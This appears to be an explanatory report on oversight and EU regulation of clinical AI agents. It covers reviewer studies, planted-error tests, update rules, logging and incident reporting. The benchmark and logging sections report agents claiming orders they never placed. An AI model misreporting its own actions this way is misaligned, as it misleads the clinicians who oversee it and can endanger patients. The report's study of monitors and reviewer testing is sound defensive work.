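Clinicians who check drafts remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, though, editing one draft took 4.5 minutes on average, six times the 45 seconds per order in the staffing example.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a small study of 50 draft discharge notes, found one invented treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors in the study removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. Six drafts left something out, but these were probably minor details, since doctors who wrote the same notes by hand left out the same item 58% of the time.

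How often staff change what the AI produced is a poor measure of oversight, though hospitals might be tempted to use it because the software already records it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors left 14.9% of 960 AI-written visit notes unedited, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. A doctor may leave a note unedited because it is good or because they didn't read it. To tell which, somebody has to know beforehand which drafts contain an error.

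### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest trial of AI that sorts cases for human readers comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to this standard or to reading with AI. The AI sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas.

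Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results had shown a 44% reduction in the work of reading mammograms, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

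At least one radiologist still read each image, so the AI replaced only second readings. For referrals, the trial supports letting an agent choose which letters a second clinician should read, but not leaving the "routine" letters unread. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the trial covered one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

The main results also measure the radiologist and the AI together, so they cannot show how often a radiologist overruled a wrong AI rating. But two years of follow-up revealed the cancers that both had missed. A hospital seldom has comparable follow-up for a blood test that its agent should have ordered but didn't.

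### AI that checks the clinician in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, reversed the roles: the clinician makes the decision, and a tool called AI Consult reads what the clinician has entered in the record and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians used an earlier version in only about 60% of visits. *Kenya's AI Consult reduces errors in 20000 clinical encounters* (Shroff, 2025) reports that the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13% in the 2025 study of more than 39,000 visits.

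Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, to work with or without the tool. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans.

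In the same trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs that came with a red alert and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the officers' decision about the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

These figures are weak evidence of whether a person catches a machine's errors, because here the machine was checking the person. They are relevant to a manufacturer that plans to show warnings to the doctor who approves the agent's orders. Few clinicians followed a red alert in full, even when it was right, so the manufacturer cannot count a warning as a blocked order. An override rate is also hard to interpret until someone has established which alerts were correct.

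### What agents get wrong in simulated records

The 2025 scores on MedAgentBench, the simulated record system described at the start, are out of date. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reports that a revised agent running on GPT-4.1 reached 91%, and much stronger models have appeared since. The benchmark also checks only that an agent's order request has the right format, then tells the agent that the request succeeded without carrying out the order.

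*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 100 tasks from real consultations between family doctors and specialists. The tasks take 27 tool calls on average. The record system saves each order, so the researchers can check what the agent did. The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks, and completed 28% on all three attempts. Models released since May 2026 will probably score higher, but an overseer mainly needs to know how agents fail.

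On average, half of the failed steps were failures of clinical reasoning, and 19% were failures to carry out an action. In the two models the researchers examined closely, outright wrong conclusions were rare, and the agent more often left out a detail, such as a dose or a monitoring plan. The most common failure in carrying out actions was an order that the agent described in its note but never placed. A doctor who reviews a queue of pending orders would not see this error, because the order is not in the queue.

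*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on real consultation cases, and omissions also made up more than 80% of the severe errors in their medical advice. In a randomised part of the study, 101 American doctors wrote better plans with AI help but often left out good recommendations that the AI had given them, so neither the AI nor the doctor could be relied on to catch omissions.

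Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions*, planted errors in agents' work, though language models did the reviewing. Ghafouri copied MedAgentBench runs without any errors and put one error into each copy, which gave 416 faulty runs. There were eight types of error:

- an action on the wrong patient
- a dose ten times too high or too low
- a wrong unit
- an order that ignored a test result
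- a skipped laboratory check
- a misquoted value
- an order that the agent reported but never placed
- a wrong code for a test, drug or referral

Six models then judged the faulty runs and the correct originals separately. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they could not tell the two apart and flagged 56% of the correct runs. In five of the eight error types, the error never changed the final answer, so a human reviewer who saw only that answer could not have found it either. When the models also saw the agent's requests and the record system's replies, they flagged only 6% to 8% of the correct runs and a far larger share of the faulty ones. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made misquoted values harder to detect.

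A review screen should therefore show what the agent requested and what the record returned, and give less space to the agent's explanation. Fixed rules also help. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory check, while a rule-based checker and the AI judges together found 97% of the planted errors. The rules covered much the same faults that Ghafouri had planted, so the detection rate would probably be lower for errors that nobody anticipated.

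### Planting errors in the review queue

A manufacturer can use the same method on human reviewers. It could first run the test on a simulated queue, as evidence for its risk file, and then with each hospital's own staff:

1. Choose the error types from the agent's known failures, including rare ones that could do serious harm.
2. Take orders that the agent drafted correctly and change one thing in each.
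3. Mix them into the queue at random times across every shift. Use only orders that can safely wait.
4. Block every planted order from reaching the laboratory. When the reviewer has decided, reveal the error and put the correct order back for approval.
5. Record whether the reviewer caught the error, the time spent, the hour of the shift and the length of the queue.
6. Count how many correct orders the reviewers reject.
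7. Repeat the test with new errors after three, six and twelve months.

Step 4 needs the most care because, if the block fails, a patient has blood drawn for an unnecessary test. The manufacturer should build the block outside the agent and test it before planting any errors.

Step 6 is needed because a reviewer who rejects every order catches every error. Ghafouri corrected for this by subtracting the share of correct runs that a judge flagged from the share of faulty runs it flagged. On this measure, a reviewer who rejects 70% of the wrong orders and 5% of the correct ones scores 65 points. If the reviewer rejects 60% of the correct ones instead, the score falls to 10, which is close to guessing. False rejections also delay tests. If 588 of a day's 600 orders are correct and reviewers reject 5% of those, about 29 patients wait for a test they needed.

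Omissions need a separate test. The manufacturer can hide one needed medical test from the agent's plan for some patients, who still get the test as usual, and count how many of these omissions the reviewers notice.

### The arithmetic

In the staffing example, 12 of the 600 orders a day, or 2%, are wrong. Reviewers who catch 70% of these miss 3.6 a day, or about 1,300 a year.

If the hospital plants 300 errors and reviewers catch all of them, the true miss rate is still probably not zero, since a reviewer who misses one error in 500 would pass such a test more often than not. At a miss rate of *p*, the chance of catching all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1% and lower when *p* is higher. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 1%. When reviewers catch every planted error, dividing 3 by the number planted approximates this bound. At a 1% miss rate, with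 12 real errors a day, reviewers would miss one about every eight days.

This assumes that the 300 results are independent. They are not if ten doctors review 30 planted errors each and some doctors are much more careful than others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of errors per reviewer and *r* is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. With *m* = 30 and a modest *r* of 0.05, the 300 results give about as much information as 122 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 2.5%. The test should therefore include many reviewers, including those who work nights.

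Judging by the experiments, a perfect score is unlikely. The table shows an invented result for the example agent, with 60 planted errors of each type.

| Error type | Caught, of 60 | Share caught | Real errors a day | Errors that pass a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 57 | 95% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Wrong test | 54 | 90% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Order that ignores an earlier result | 45 | 75% | 3 | 0.75 |
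| Skipped check before the order | 30 | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Misquoted value in the reasons given | 24 | 40% | 4 | 2.4 |
| All types | 210 of 300 | 70% | 12 | 4.8 |

In real use, these reviewers catch only 60% of errors and let 4.8 through each day, as the table shows, because the agent makes hard-to-spot errors more often than easy ones. Their 70% catch rate on the planted errors would suggest that only 3.6 get through. A manufacturer that reports a single catch rate can raise it by planting more wrong-patient errors, which reviewers catch more easily.

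The results for each type of error are less certain than the total. For 210 of 300, the true rate probably lies between 65% and 75%, but for 30 of 60 it probably lies between about 37% and 63%. Splitting each type's results by hour would leave two or three errors in each cell, too few to be useful. Dividing the 24 hours into three shifts with 100 errors each would work better, because it gives each shift's rate to within about nine percentage points. If the night shift looks weak, the hospital can plant more errors then and look at individual hours.

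Repeating the test shows whether reviewers become less careful as they get used to the agent. With 300 planted errors in each round, a fall in the share caught from 85% to 75% is larger than chance would explain, but a fall to 80% could be chance. To detect a slow decline, the hospital would have to pool several rounds or plant more errors.

### Whether planted errors change how people review

The main objection is that reviewers who know about the test will look harder, so it measures them at their best. Planting errors also makes them more common, which probably keeps reviewers more alert. Ten planted errors a day would raise the share of wrong orders from 2% to 3.6%. Keeping the test secret would avoid only the first problem, and it would be hard to reconcile with the hospital's duty to inform staff about the system. It would also damage trust badly once someone found out.

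A hospital can account for any extra alertness that testing causes by planting two errors a day for as long as it uses the agent. The alertness then becomes part of normal review, so the test measures the rate at which clinicians catch errors in everyday use. The planted errors raise the share of wrong orders only to 2.3%, but collecting 300 results takes five months. A manufacturer that needs an answer sooner can run a short, intensive test and treat the result as a best case, so a poor result is conclusive but a good one still needs confirming in normal use.

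The hospital can also check the results of the planted-error test against real errors. If 12 orders a day are wrong and reviewers approve 3.6 of them, about 6 in every 1,000 approved orders should be wrong. A second clinician, who does not know what the first one decided, rereads 1,000 approved orders. Finding 15 errors would mean either that reviewers miss more real errors than planted ones or that the agent makes more errors than the manufacturer thought.

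Staff may also object that the test is a trap. If managers see individual scores, reviewers have a reason to reject anything doubtful, which makes patients wait longer for tests. Showing each reviewer their own results and giving managers only group figures is fairer and probably gives better data.

### What counts as failure

The manufacturer should set the limits before the test starts, as it must for the agent's accuracy. The review should fail if any of these happens:

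- **A dangerous error gets through too often.** For wrong-patient orders, the limit might be a 95% upper bound of 5% on the miss rate. With 60 planted errors, reviewers pass only if they catch every one. The invented reviewers missed 3, so their true miss rate could be as high as 12%, and they fail.
- **One shift or error type falls below its own limit,** even if the average is fine.
- **The catch rate drops between rounds** by more than chance would explain.
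- **Reviewers reject so many correct orders** that the delays do more harm than the errors they stop.
- **Real errors among approved orders are clearly more common** than the planted test predicted.

If reviewers fail the test, the manufacturer cannot count their review as a control for that kind of error and has to recalculate the remaining risk without it. More training is the cheapest response but probably a weak one, since the doctors in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of it. For the skipped checks in the table, a fixed rule that blocks the order until the check is in the record would be more effective than any reviewer. To prevent misquoted values, the software can copy the number straight from the record instead of letting the model write it. Where neither is possible, the hospital can send fewer orders to each reviewer and test again, or stop using the agent for that kind of order.

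## Handling updates, logs and incidents once the agent is in use

An agent built on a language model changes most often because its model changes. The example agent sends each referral letter to a model that another company runs. Suppose that company releases a new version in March and announces that it will switch off the old one in September. Model suppliers usually offer dated versions that stay fixed and a general name that always points to the newest version. If the agent uses the general name, its rankings can change overnight without the manufacturer doing anything. The manufacturer should therefore tie the agent to a dated version and choose when to switch. It must then determine whether the switch needs a new assessment, for which the AI Act and the MDR use different tests.

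### The same change under two tests

Under the AI Act, a change to the system requires a new conformity assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. MDCG points out that the system needs a new assessment even if it stays with the hospital that already uses it.

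Under Annex IX, section 4.10 of the MDR, the manufacturer of a class III device needs its notified body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The manufacturer of a class IIb agent has much the same duty through its contract with the notified body, because Annex VII obliges notified bodies to have manufacturers submit planned changes to the design or intended use for prior approval.

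A new model could always affect performance, so the MDR requires the manufacturer to go to its notified body every time. The AI Act is less clear. If the new model ranks many letters differently but still passes every threshold, the manufacturer can argue that compliance is unaffected. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes that regulators ask whether accuracy, or qualities such as bias and robustness, have changed significantly. Under that test, even an improvement might count as a significant change.

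*Article 96* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, among other topics. MDCG will then have to work out what they mean for devices. Schnurr suggests borrowing from MDCG's existing guidance on software changes, which has a flowchart and worked examples. That guidance was written for older devices in the MDR's transition period and treats a changed algorithm as a significant change.

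Schnurr notes that under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects that a change does not affect. After a switch to a new language model, the manufacturer might be able to reuse its tests of the booking rules and login system, but not much of its clinical evidence. If the agent was on the market before the high-risk rules began, the switch may also end its exemption from those rules, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains.

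### Planning the switch

If a notified body accepted a replacement model as a planned change under the AI Act, the manufacturer could avoid a new assessment under that Act but still need approval under the MDR. MDCG exempts planned changes from the MDR's approval duty only for systems that continue to learn after sale, which the example agent does not do.

The plan is still worth writing, because the notified body will want the same evidence either way. The IMDRF, the regulators' forum behind the classification grid, is working on guidance for such plans, and MDCG expects the EU to build on it. A plan for the example agent could cover:

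- the tests a new model must pass, with thresholds for each patient group and for failures of the appointment system
- a silent trial, in which the new model ranks live referrals but nobody sees or acts on its rankings
- the results that would make the manufacturer abandon the switch, and how it would return to the old version
- what hospitals will learn about the change, and when

The trial should be silent for legal as well as clinical reasons. Schnurr points out that testing a new version on some users of a live service could count as deploying the modified system.

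Comparing the two models requires checking which letters each one misses, as well as how many. In an invented example, the current model misses 10 of 400 fresh urgent letters and the new one misses 6. Both miss the same 2, so the new model catches 8 that the current one misses but misses 4 that the current one catches. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 would occur by chance about 39% of the time, so the test has not shown an improvement. And if all 4 new misses are letters from doctors writing in a second language, and none of the 8 new catches are, the agent has become worse for those doctors' patients.

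Small updates can also add up to a substantial change. Schnurr suggests that authorities could check for this from time to time, though he would keep routine updates outside the rules. (His paper belongs to a series by the think tank CERRE that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.) A manufacturer can guard against gradual drift by comparing each new version with both the previous version and the one its notified body assessed.

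### Five changes sorted

| Change | AI Act | MDR |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Probably substantial, unless the first assessment covered it | Approval |
| New prompt | Substantial if it shifts rankings or orders enough to affect compliance | Approval if it could affect them |
| New tool | Substantial if the agent gains a new kind of clinical action | Approval, and perhaps a higher class |
| New hospital | No change, if the setting matches the intended purpose | No change, on the same condition |
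| New patient group | Substantial, because the intended purpose changes | Approval and new clinical evidence |

A prompt, the standing instructions that the agent sends to the model with each letter, is the easiest of these to change, and the effects of changing it are the easiest to underestimate. Rewording the appointment confirmation message is routine, but adding "be concise" to the ranking instructions might lead the agent to drop a symptom from its summary. Nobody can tell from the wording what a new instruction will do, so the manufacturer should run the full ranking test after every change to a prompt that the ranking step uses.

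The significance of a new tool depends mainly on what it lets the agent do. Letting the agent read the waiting list is a smaller change than letting it prescribe. Prescribing would change the intended purpose and could put the agent in class III under Rule 22.

Selling the same version to another hospital does not modify the agent, but the new hospital may differ from the ones in the tests. Its referral letters may be shorter, or its record system may respond more slowly. A trial on a few hundred local letters before the agent goes live would show whether the manufacturer's accuracy figures hold there.

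Extending the agent from adults to children changes its intended purpose, however well it performs. If the stated purpose always included children but the first tests included few of them, the manufacturer has a gap in its evidence, even if it calls the extension an update.

### When the hospital makes the change

As in the earlier example of children's referrals, a hospital that changes the agent can become its provider under the AI Act and its manufacturer under Article 16 of the MDR. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a hospital also becomes the provider if it merely puts its own name on a high-risk system. (Article 16 of the AI Act is something else: the list of duties that the hospital would take on.)

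Settings that the manufacturer designed and tested should not cause regulatory problems. Schnurr describes a harder case from recruitment, in which staff use the vendor's own menu to lower the cut-off for a shortlist, changing the risk without changing the code. The agent's manufacturer can avoid such cases by stating a tested range, for example that between 10% and 25% of referrals may be marked urgent, and blocking settings outside it.

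Free-text instructions are riskier for the hospital. Article 16 of the MDR applies if a modification *may* affect compliance, while the AI Act's definition requires an actual effect. If the hospital adds "be concise" to the ranking instructions, it has arguably become the manufacturer under the MDR. Whether it has also become the provider under the AI Act depends on whether the change actually affects compliance, which it probably has not tested. A hospital that wants the changed version only for its own patients might try to use the MDR's in-house exemption, but it would have to explain why the unchanged product does not meet its needs.

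Once a hospital becomes the provider of a specific system, the original company is no longer its provider but must still help the hospital. The July 2026 amendment specified that this help includes technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. A company can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. That makes sense for a booking agent, but hardly for a triage agent that was high-risk from the start. The MDR has no matching duty to help.

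According to Schnurr, the AI Act does not appear to require a hospital to tell the original provider about a modification. The original provider might then keep sending updates tested on a version the hospital no longer runs. The purchase contract can require the hospital to report modifications.

### What the model supplier must hand over

A company that supplies only the language model has less definite duties, which depend on the written agreement with the agent's manufacturer that Article 25(4) requires. The July amendment added AI models to Article 25(4) by name. It also made breaches of that paragraph punishable by fines, according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

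The paragraph does not list what the supplier has to hand over, so the manufacturer has to negotiate it. The documentation, known failure modes and test access that a new provider can demand make a sensible minimum. For an agent that depends on one model, the agreement should also cover:

- notice of withdrawal that is longer than the manufacturer needs for testing and its notified body's approval
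- access to the new version while the old one still runs
- a promise to preserve a version if an incident involves it
- how long the supplier keeps records of what the model received and returned

A supplier may prefer to forbid medical use in its terms. Schnurr finds it unclear whether such a ban frees the supplier from Article 25(4), which, unlike the rule for original providers, has no opt-out. A manufacturer that ignores the ban and relies on Article 25 to force cooperation takes a large risk, because the supplier can probably end the contract.

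### What to log and how long to keep it

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, but the Act does not specify which fields medical devices must log.

The manufacturer and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If the agent runs on the manufacturer's servers, most of the logs will be there, so the hospital should make sure it can get them. By August 2027, the Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements for medical devices, including the manufacturer's logging duties in Articles 12 and 19. It cannot use that power to limit the hospital's duties in Article 26.

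Six months is too short a time to keep triage logs. If the agent wrongly ranks a referral as routine in June, the patient may not be diagnosed until the following winter. The manufacturer has to keep its technical documentation for ten years under both laws, so it could still have documents showing how the agent was meant to work years after deleting the logs of what it did. It is safer to keep logs of clinical actions for as long as the patient's record, and to state the reason for data protection purposes.

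To reconstruct one order, an investigator has to answer these questions:

| Question | Records needed | Who probably holds them |
|---|---|---|
| What started the order? | Event, patient identifier, time | Manufacturer |
| What did the agent read? | Identifier and version of each document, and the exact text the model received | Manufacturer and hospital |
| Which version was running? | Versions of the model, prompt, tools and fixed rules, plus the hospital's settings | Manufacturer |
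| What did the agent do? | Every request to the record system and every reply | Both, in separate logs |
| Who could have stopped it? | Reviewer, time, what the screen showed, the decision | Hospital |
| What happened next? | Cancellation, blood draw, scan, result | Hospital |

To answer the second question, the manufacturer can store a fingerprint of each letter, a short code computed from its text, instead of a second copy. It can later check that the letter in the patient record still produces the same code. The agent and the record system should both keep logs, because agents sometimes report orders they never placed. The two systems' clocks must agree, or the investigator may not be able to tell whether a doctor approved an order before or after the laboratory received it.

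The investigator will also want to rerun the case many times, because a language model can answer the same letter differently each time. If 3 of 50 repeats on the same version produce the wrong ranking, the true error rate for that letter is probably between 1% and 17%, which suggests an occasional error. If 48 of the 50 are wrong, the agent will almost always fail on that letter, and probably on similar ones. The investigator cannot run this test if the supplier has deleted the model version.

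### Monitoring after sale

The MDR already requires manufacturers to collect and analyse experience with their devices. For class IIb and III devices, they must update a safety report at least once a year. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents. The AI Act adds a monitoring plan, which can be part of the MDR plan. The Commission's template for it is due by 2 September 2027. The repeat tests of reviewers belong in the same plan.

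MDCG considers the main addition to be the duty to monitor, where relevant, how the system interacts with other AI systems. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses this estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, as planned, and it becomes more accurate. The alarms may still get worse, even though the second system is unchanged, because its maker tested it on the old estimates. The example agent could have the same problem if it read another product's summaries instead of the original letters.

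Ordinary sampling is slow to reveal such a decline. In the earlier example, the agent received 1,000 referrals a week, ranked 850 as routine and missed 5 urgent ones. If staff reread 100 routine letters a week, they would find a missed case about every 12 days. If the number of misses doubled to 10 a week, then even after 15 weeks the hospital would have only about a three-in-four chance of telling the increase from random variation, assuming it kept the risk of a false alarm below one in twenty.

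A fixed set of test letters gives a faster warning. If the agent ranks the same few hundred letters every night, a sudden shift in the rankings shows that something in the model, prompt or software has changed. This test won't detect a change in the incoming letters, so the hospital needs the sampling too.

### One missed referral and two reporting clocks

Suppose the agent holds certificates under both laws. In June 2029 a family doctor refers a woman who is tired and losing weight. The agent leaves the weight loss out of its summary and ranks her as routine, and a clinician who reads only the summary confirms the ranking. On 1 October, before her appointment, she needs emergency surgery for a tumour blocking her bowel. On 2 October a surgeon finds the June referral letter, and on 3 October the hospital tells the manufacturer.

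This is a serious incident even though a clinician confirmed the ranking, because both laws cover harm that a system causes indirectly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives a nearly identical example, in which a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.

| | MDR, Article 87 | AI Act, Article 73 |
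|---|---|---|
| Usual limit | 15 days | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 10 days | 15 days |
| Shortest limit | 2 days, for a serious public health threat | 2 days, for a widespread infringement or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Clock starts when | The manufacturer becomes aware | The manufacturer or, where applicable, the hospital becomes aware |
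| Near misses | Included | Not included |
| What a device manufacturer reports | Harm to health | Only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations |

These deadlines are outer limits. Under both laws, the manufacturer has to report immediately once it has established a link, or a reasonable possibility of one, and it can send an incomplete report first. For this incident, the 15-day limit under the MDR ends on 18 October. The ten-day limit for an unanticipated deterioration probably does not apply, because regulators have usually called a deterioration "unanticipated" if the manufacturer's risk analysis did not consider its cause, and the joint risk file lists this hazard. If the manufacturer has any doubt, it should report by 13 October, the ten-day limit.

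Paragraph 10 of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, shown in the last row of the table, limits AI Act notifications for AI systems that are medical devices to infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The manufacturer therefore reports the woman's surgery to the device authority under the MDR and does not report it again under the AI Act.

That could change during the investigation. Suppose the manufacturer finds, from a year of referrals, that the agent misses urgent patients from one ethnic minority four times as often as others. This may be unlawful discrimination, so an AI Act report could be due within 15 days of the discovery. The European Commission's draft would limit reports to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, so a pattern across a hospital might qualify but a single patient would not. If the same flaw is harming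 patients in three member states, it could count as a widespread infringement, and the report would be due within two days. Manufacturers will have little help in judging this, because the draft's example for medical devices is still blank.

The hospital has its own duty to inform the manufacturer immediately and then the AI Act authority. In the Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). If the manufacturer does not respond within 24 hours, the reporting duties pass to the hospital, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. Article 26, which sets out the hospital's duty, lacks the exception for devices, so a cautious hospital would also inform the AI Act authority about the surgery. It should record when it discovered the incident and whom it told, since the draft form in the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents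 under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has fields for the dates of the incident, its detection and the manufacturer's awareness.

Under both laws, the manufacturer must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the agent and could obscure the cause of the incident. The Commission's draft gives software updates, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files as examples of alterations. Meanwhile, the hospital can protect other patients by switching off automatic ranking and having clinicians read every letter. The manufacturer preserves the versions and logs, including those from June that it could otherwise delete in December, and informs the authority before it changes anything. A correction for all hospitals must also be reported under the MDR, normally in advance, and may need the notified body's approval like any other change.

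When a hospital builds an agent for its own use, harm to patients' health may not be reportable under either law. The reporting duty in Article 87 of the MDR does not apply to in-house devices, and Article 73 of the AI Act excludes harm to health from the incidents that must be reported for medical devices in general. Under these rules, a death linked to an in-house emergency triage agent might not have to be reported to any product-safety authority unless national law requires it.

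Non-compliance also makes it easier for an injured patient to win compensation from the manufacturer. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court must presume a defect if the patient shows that the agent breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. An inadequate control for missed urgent referrals would probably trigger this presumption, but late registration would not. The court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as the directive requires, which could happen if it has deleted the agent's logs. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, but it cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the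 sale if its own update caused it. A hospital that substantially modifies the agent outside the manufacturer's control and puts it into service can itself be liable as a manufacturer. National law still governs the hospital's liability for its doctors' mistakes.

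## The dispute over keeping medical devices under both laws

When the example agent gets a new language model, its manufacturer has to apply two different legal tests to the change. The agent's notified body also needs two designations to do a single assessment. Both requirements arise because the MDR is in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, and lawmakers disagree about whether it should stay there.

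Two measures could reduce the overlap. The July 2026 amendment added Article 2(13) to the AI Act, which keeps devices in Section A but requires the Commission to limit individual AI Act duties where the MDR already has matching ones. The Commission's proposed MDR reform of December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, would move the MDR to Section B, and very little of the AI Act would then apply directly to certified devices.

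### How the question stayed open

The Commission has backed both approaches. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay the high-risk rules but keep the AI Act as one law for all sectors, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. Less than a month later, it proposed moving medical devices out of that single framework. Amand-Eeckhout's *Medical devices* (2026), a European Parliament research service briefing, describes the later proposal as part of a package to make the health sector more resilient and competitive.

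Parliament's position of 26 March 2026 on the Digital Omnibus would have abolished Section A and moved every law on that list to Section B, as IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* explains. The member states wanted to keep parallel requirements, and the final text moved only machinery to Section B. After the provisional deal in May, the law firm Taylor Wessing wrote in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that it expected the MDR reform to become the main forum for settling the overlap.

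Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS reported that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. It probably kept the move to Section B, at least in substance, because the TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV testing companies, warned the same day about exemptions from the AI Act.

The member states adopted their common position on 8 December. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* welcomes some progress in it but criticises lower safety requirements for AI. If the criticism is fair, the member states have given up part of what they defended in the spring. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on one text, which the European Commission expected them to adopt in the second quarter of 2027.

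### What Article 2(13) can remove

Under Article 2(13), the Commission may limit an AI Act duty for high-risk products if the product's own law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that duty does, and if the limit does not lower the AI Act's overall level of protection. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts (rules it makes under a power lawmakers have given it) that specify the AI systems, duties and conditions involved and the extent of each limit.

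The power covers Articles 9 to 15, which contain most of the product requirements, and Articles 17 to 25, which mainly concern manufacturers and their suppliers. It does not cover conformity assessment, incident reporting or the hospital's duties.

Because the conditions apply to each duty separately, manufacturers may gain less than they hope. The Commission could limit much of what the AI Act requires on documentation and quality management, but manufacturers can already merge that paperwork. The MDR has no full equivalent for the duties that create extra work, such as searching for bias and logging over the system's lifetime. A delegated act that exempted devices from logging would probably not survive a challenge at the Court of Justice.

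A delegated act may also come too late to help some manufacturers. Parliament and the member states have three months to object to one, and they can extend that period by another three. An act adopted on the last permitted day would take effect in November 2027 at the earliest. A manufacturer that wants a class IIb agent certified by August 2028 will usually have signed with its notified body by then, and may already have written documents that it turns out not to need.

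### What a move to Section B would remove

Under Article 2(2), as amended in July, only a few AI Act provisions apply to high-risk products in Section B. They are the classification rule in Article 6(1), Article 60a on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or deal with transitions and reviews. The sandbox rules apply only if the sector's law has incorporated the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

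Read literally, the list leaves out much more than the product requirements in Articles 8 to 15. These would also stop applying to a certified triage agent:

- the hospital's duties under Article 26, including the duty to assign trained overseers
- the written agreement with the model supplier under Article 25(4)
- the duty to tell patients that they are dealing with AI
- the duty to report infringements of fundamental rights
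- the permission in Article 4a to use sensitive data to test for bias

Losing Article 4a would be an odd result, because manufacturers would find it harder to justify using the data needed to check how their agents rank ethnic minorities. The GDPR has a separate ground for using such data to ensure the quality and safety of medical devices, but it needs a basis in EU or national law.

The move would also treat similar emergency triage tools differently. Article 2(2) covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), which for devices means those that a notified body assesses. The certified agent, which reads the symptoms and chooses the triage level, might therefore have to meet almost none of the AI Act's high-risk rules. A simple tool that sorts emergency patients by levels a nurse has assigned is not a device, so it would still have to meet all of them, as would an agent that a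 hospital built for itself.

It might not escape completely, because emergency triage is also listed in Annex III. The word "only" in Article 2(2) supports the exemption, but a national authority could reply that Article 2(2) limits what follows from Article 6(1) and does not affect a separate classification under Annex III. Lawmakers could settle the question with a one-sentence clarification.

The move would take effect when the reform entered into force, 20 days after publication, while most of the reform would apply six months later. If lawmakers adopt it in spring 2027, the Commission's delegated acts under Article 2(13) will no longer matter for devices, and the high-risk rules will never start to apply to them. If the negotiations last beyond August 2028, those rules will apply to devices until the move takes effect.

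### Other changes in the reform

Several other parts of the reform would affect clinical agents wherever the MDR ends up in Annex I, besides the new Rule 11:

- **Changes after certification.** Notified bodies would have to distinguish between changes that a manufacturer can make freely, changes it must announce and changes that need approval. Where appropriate, the two would agree on a plan for future changes, which could cover a replacement language model.
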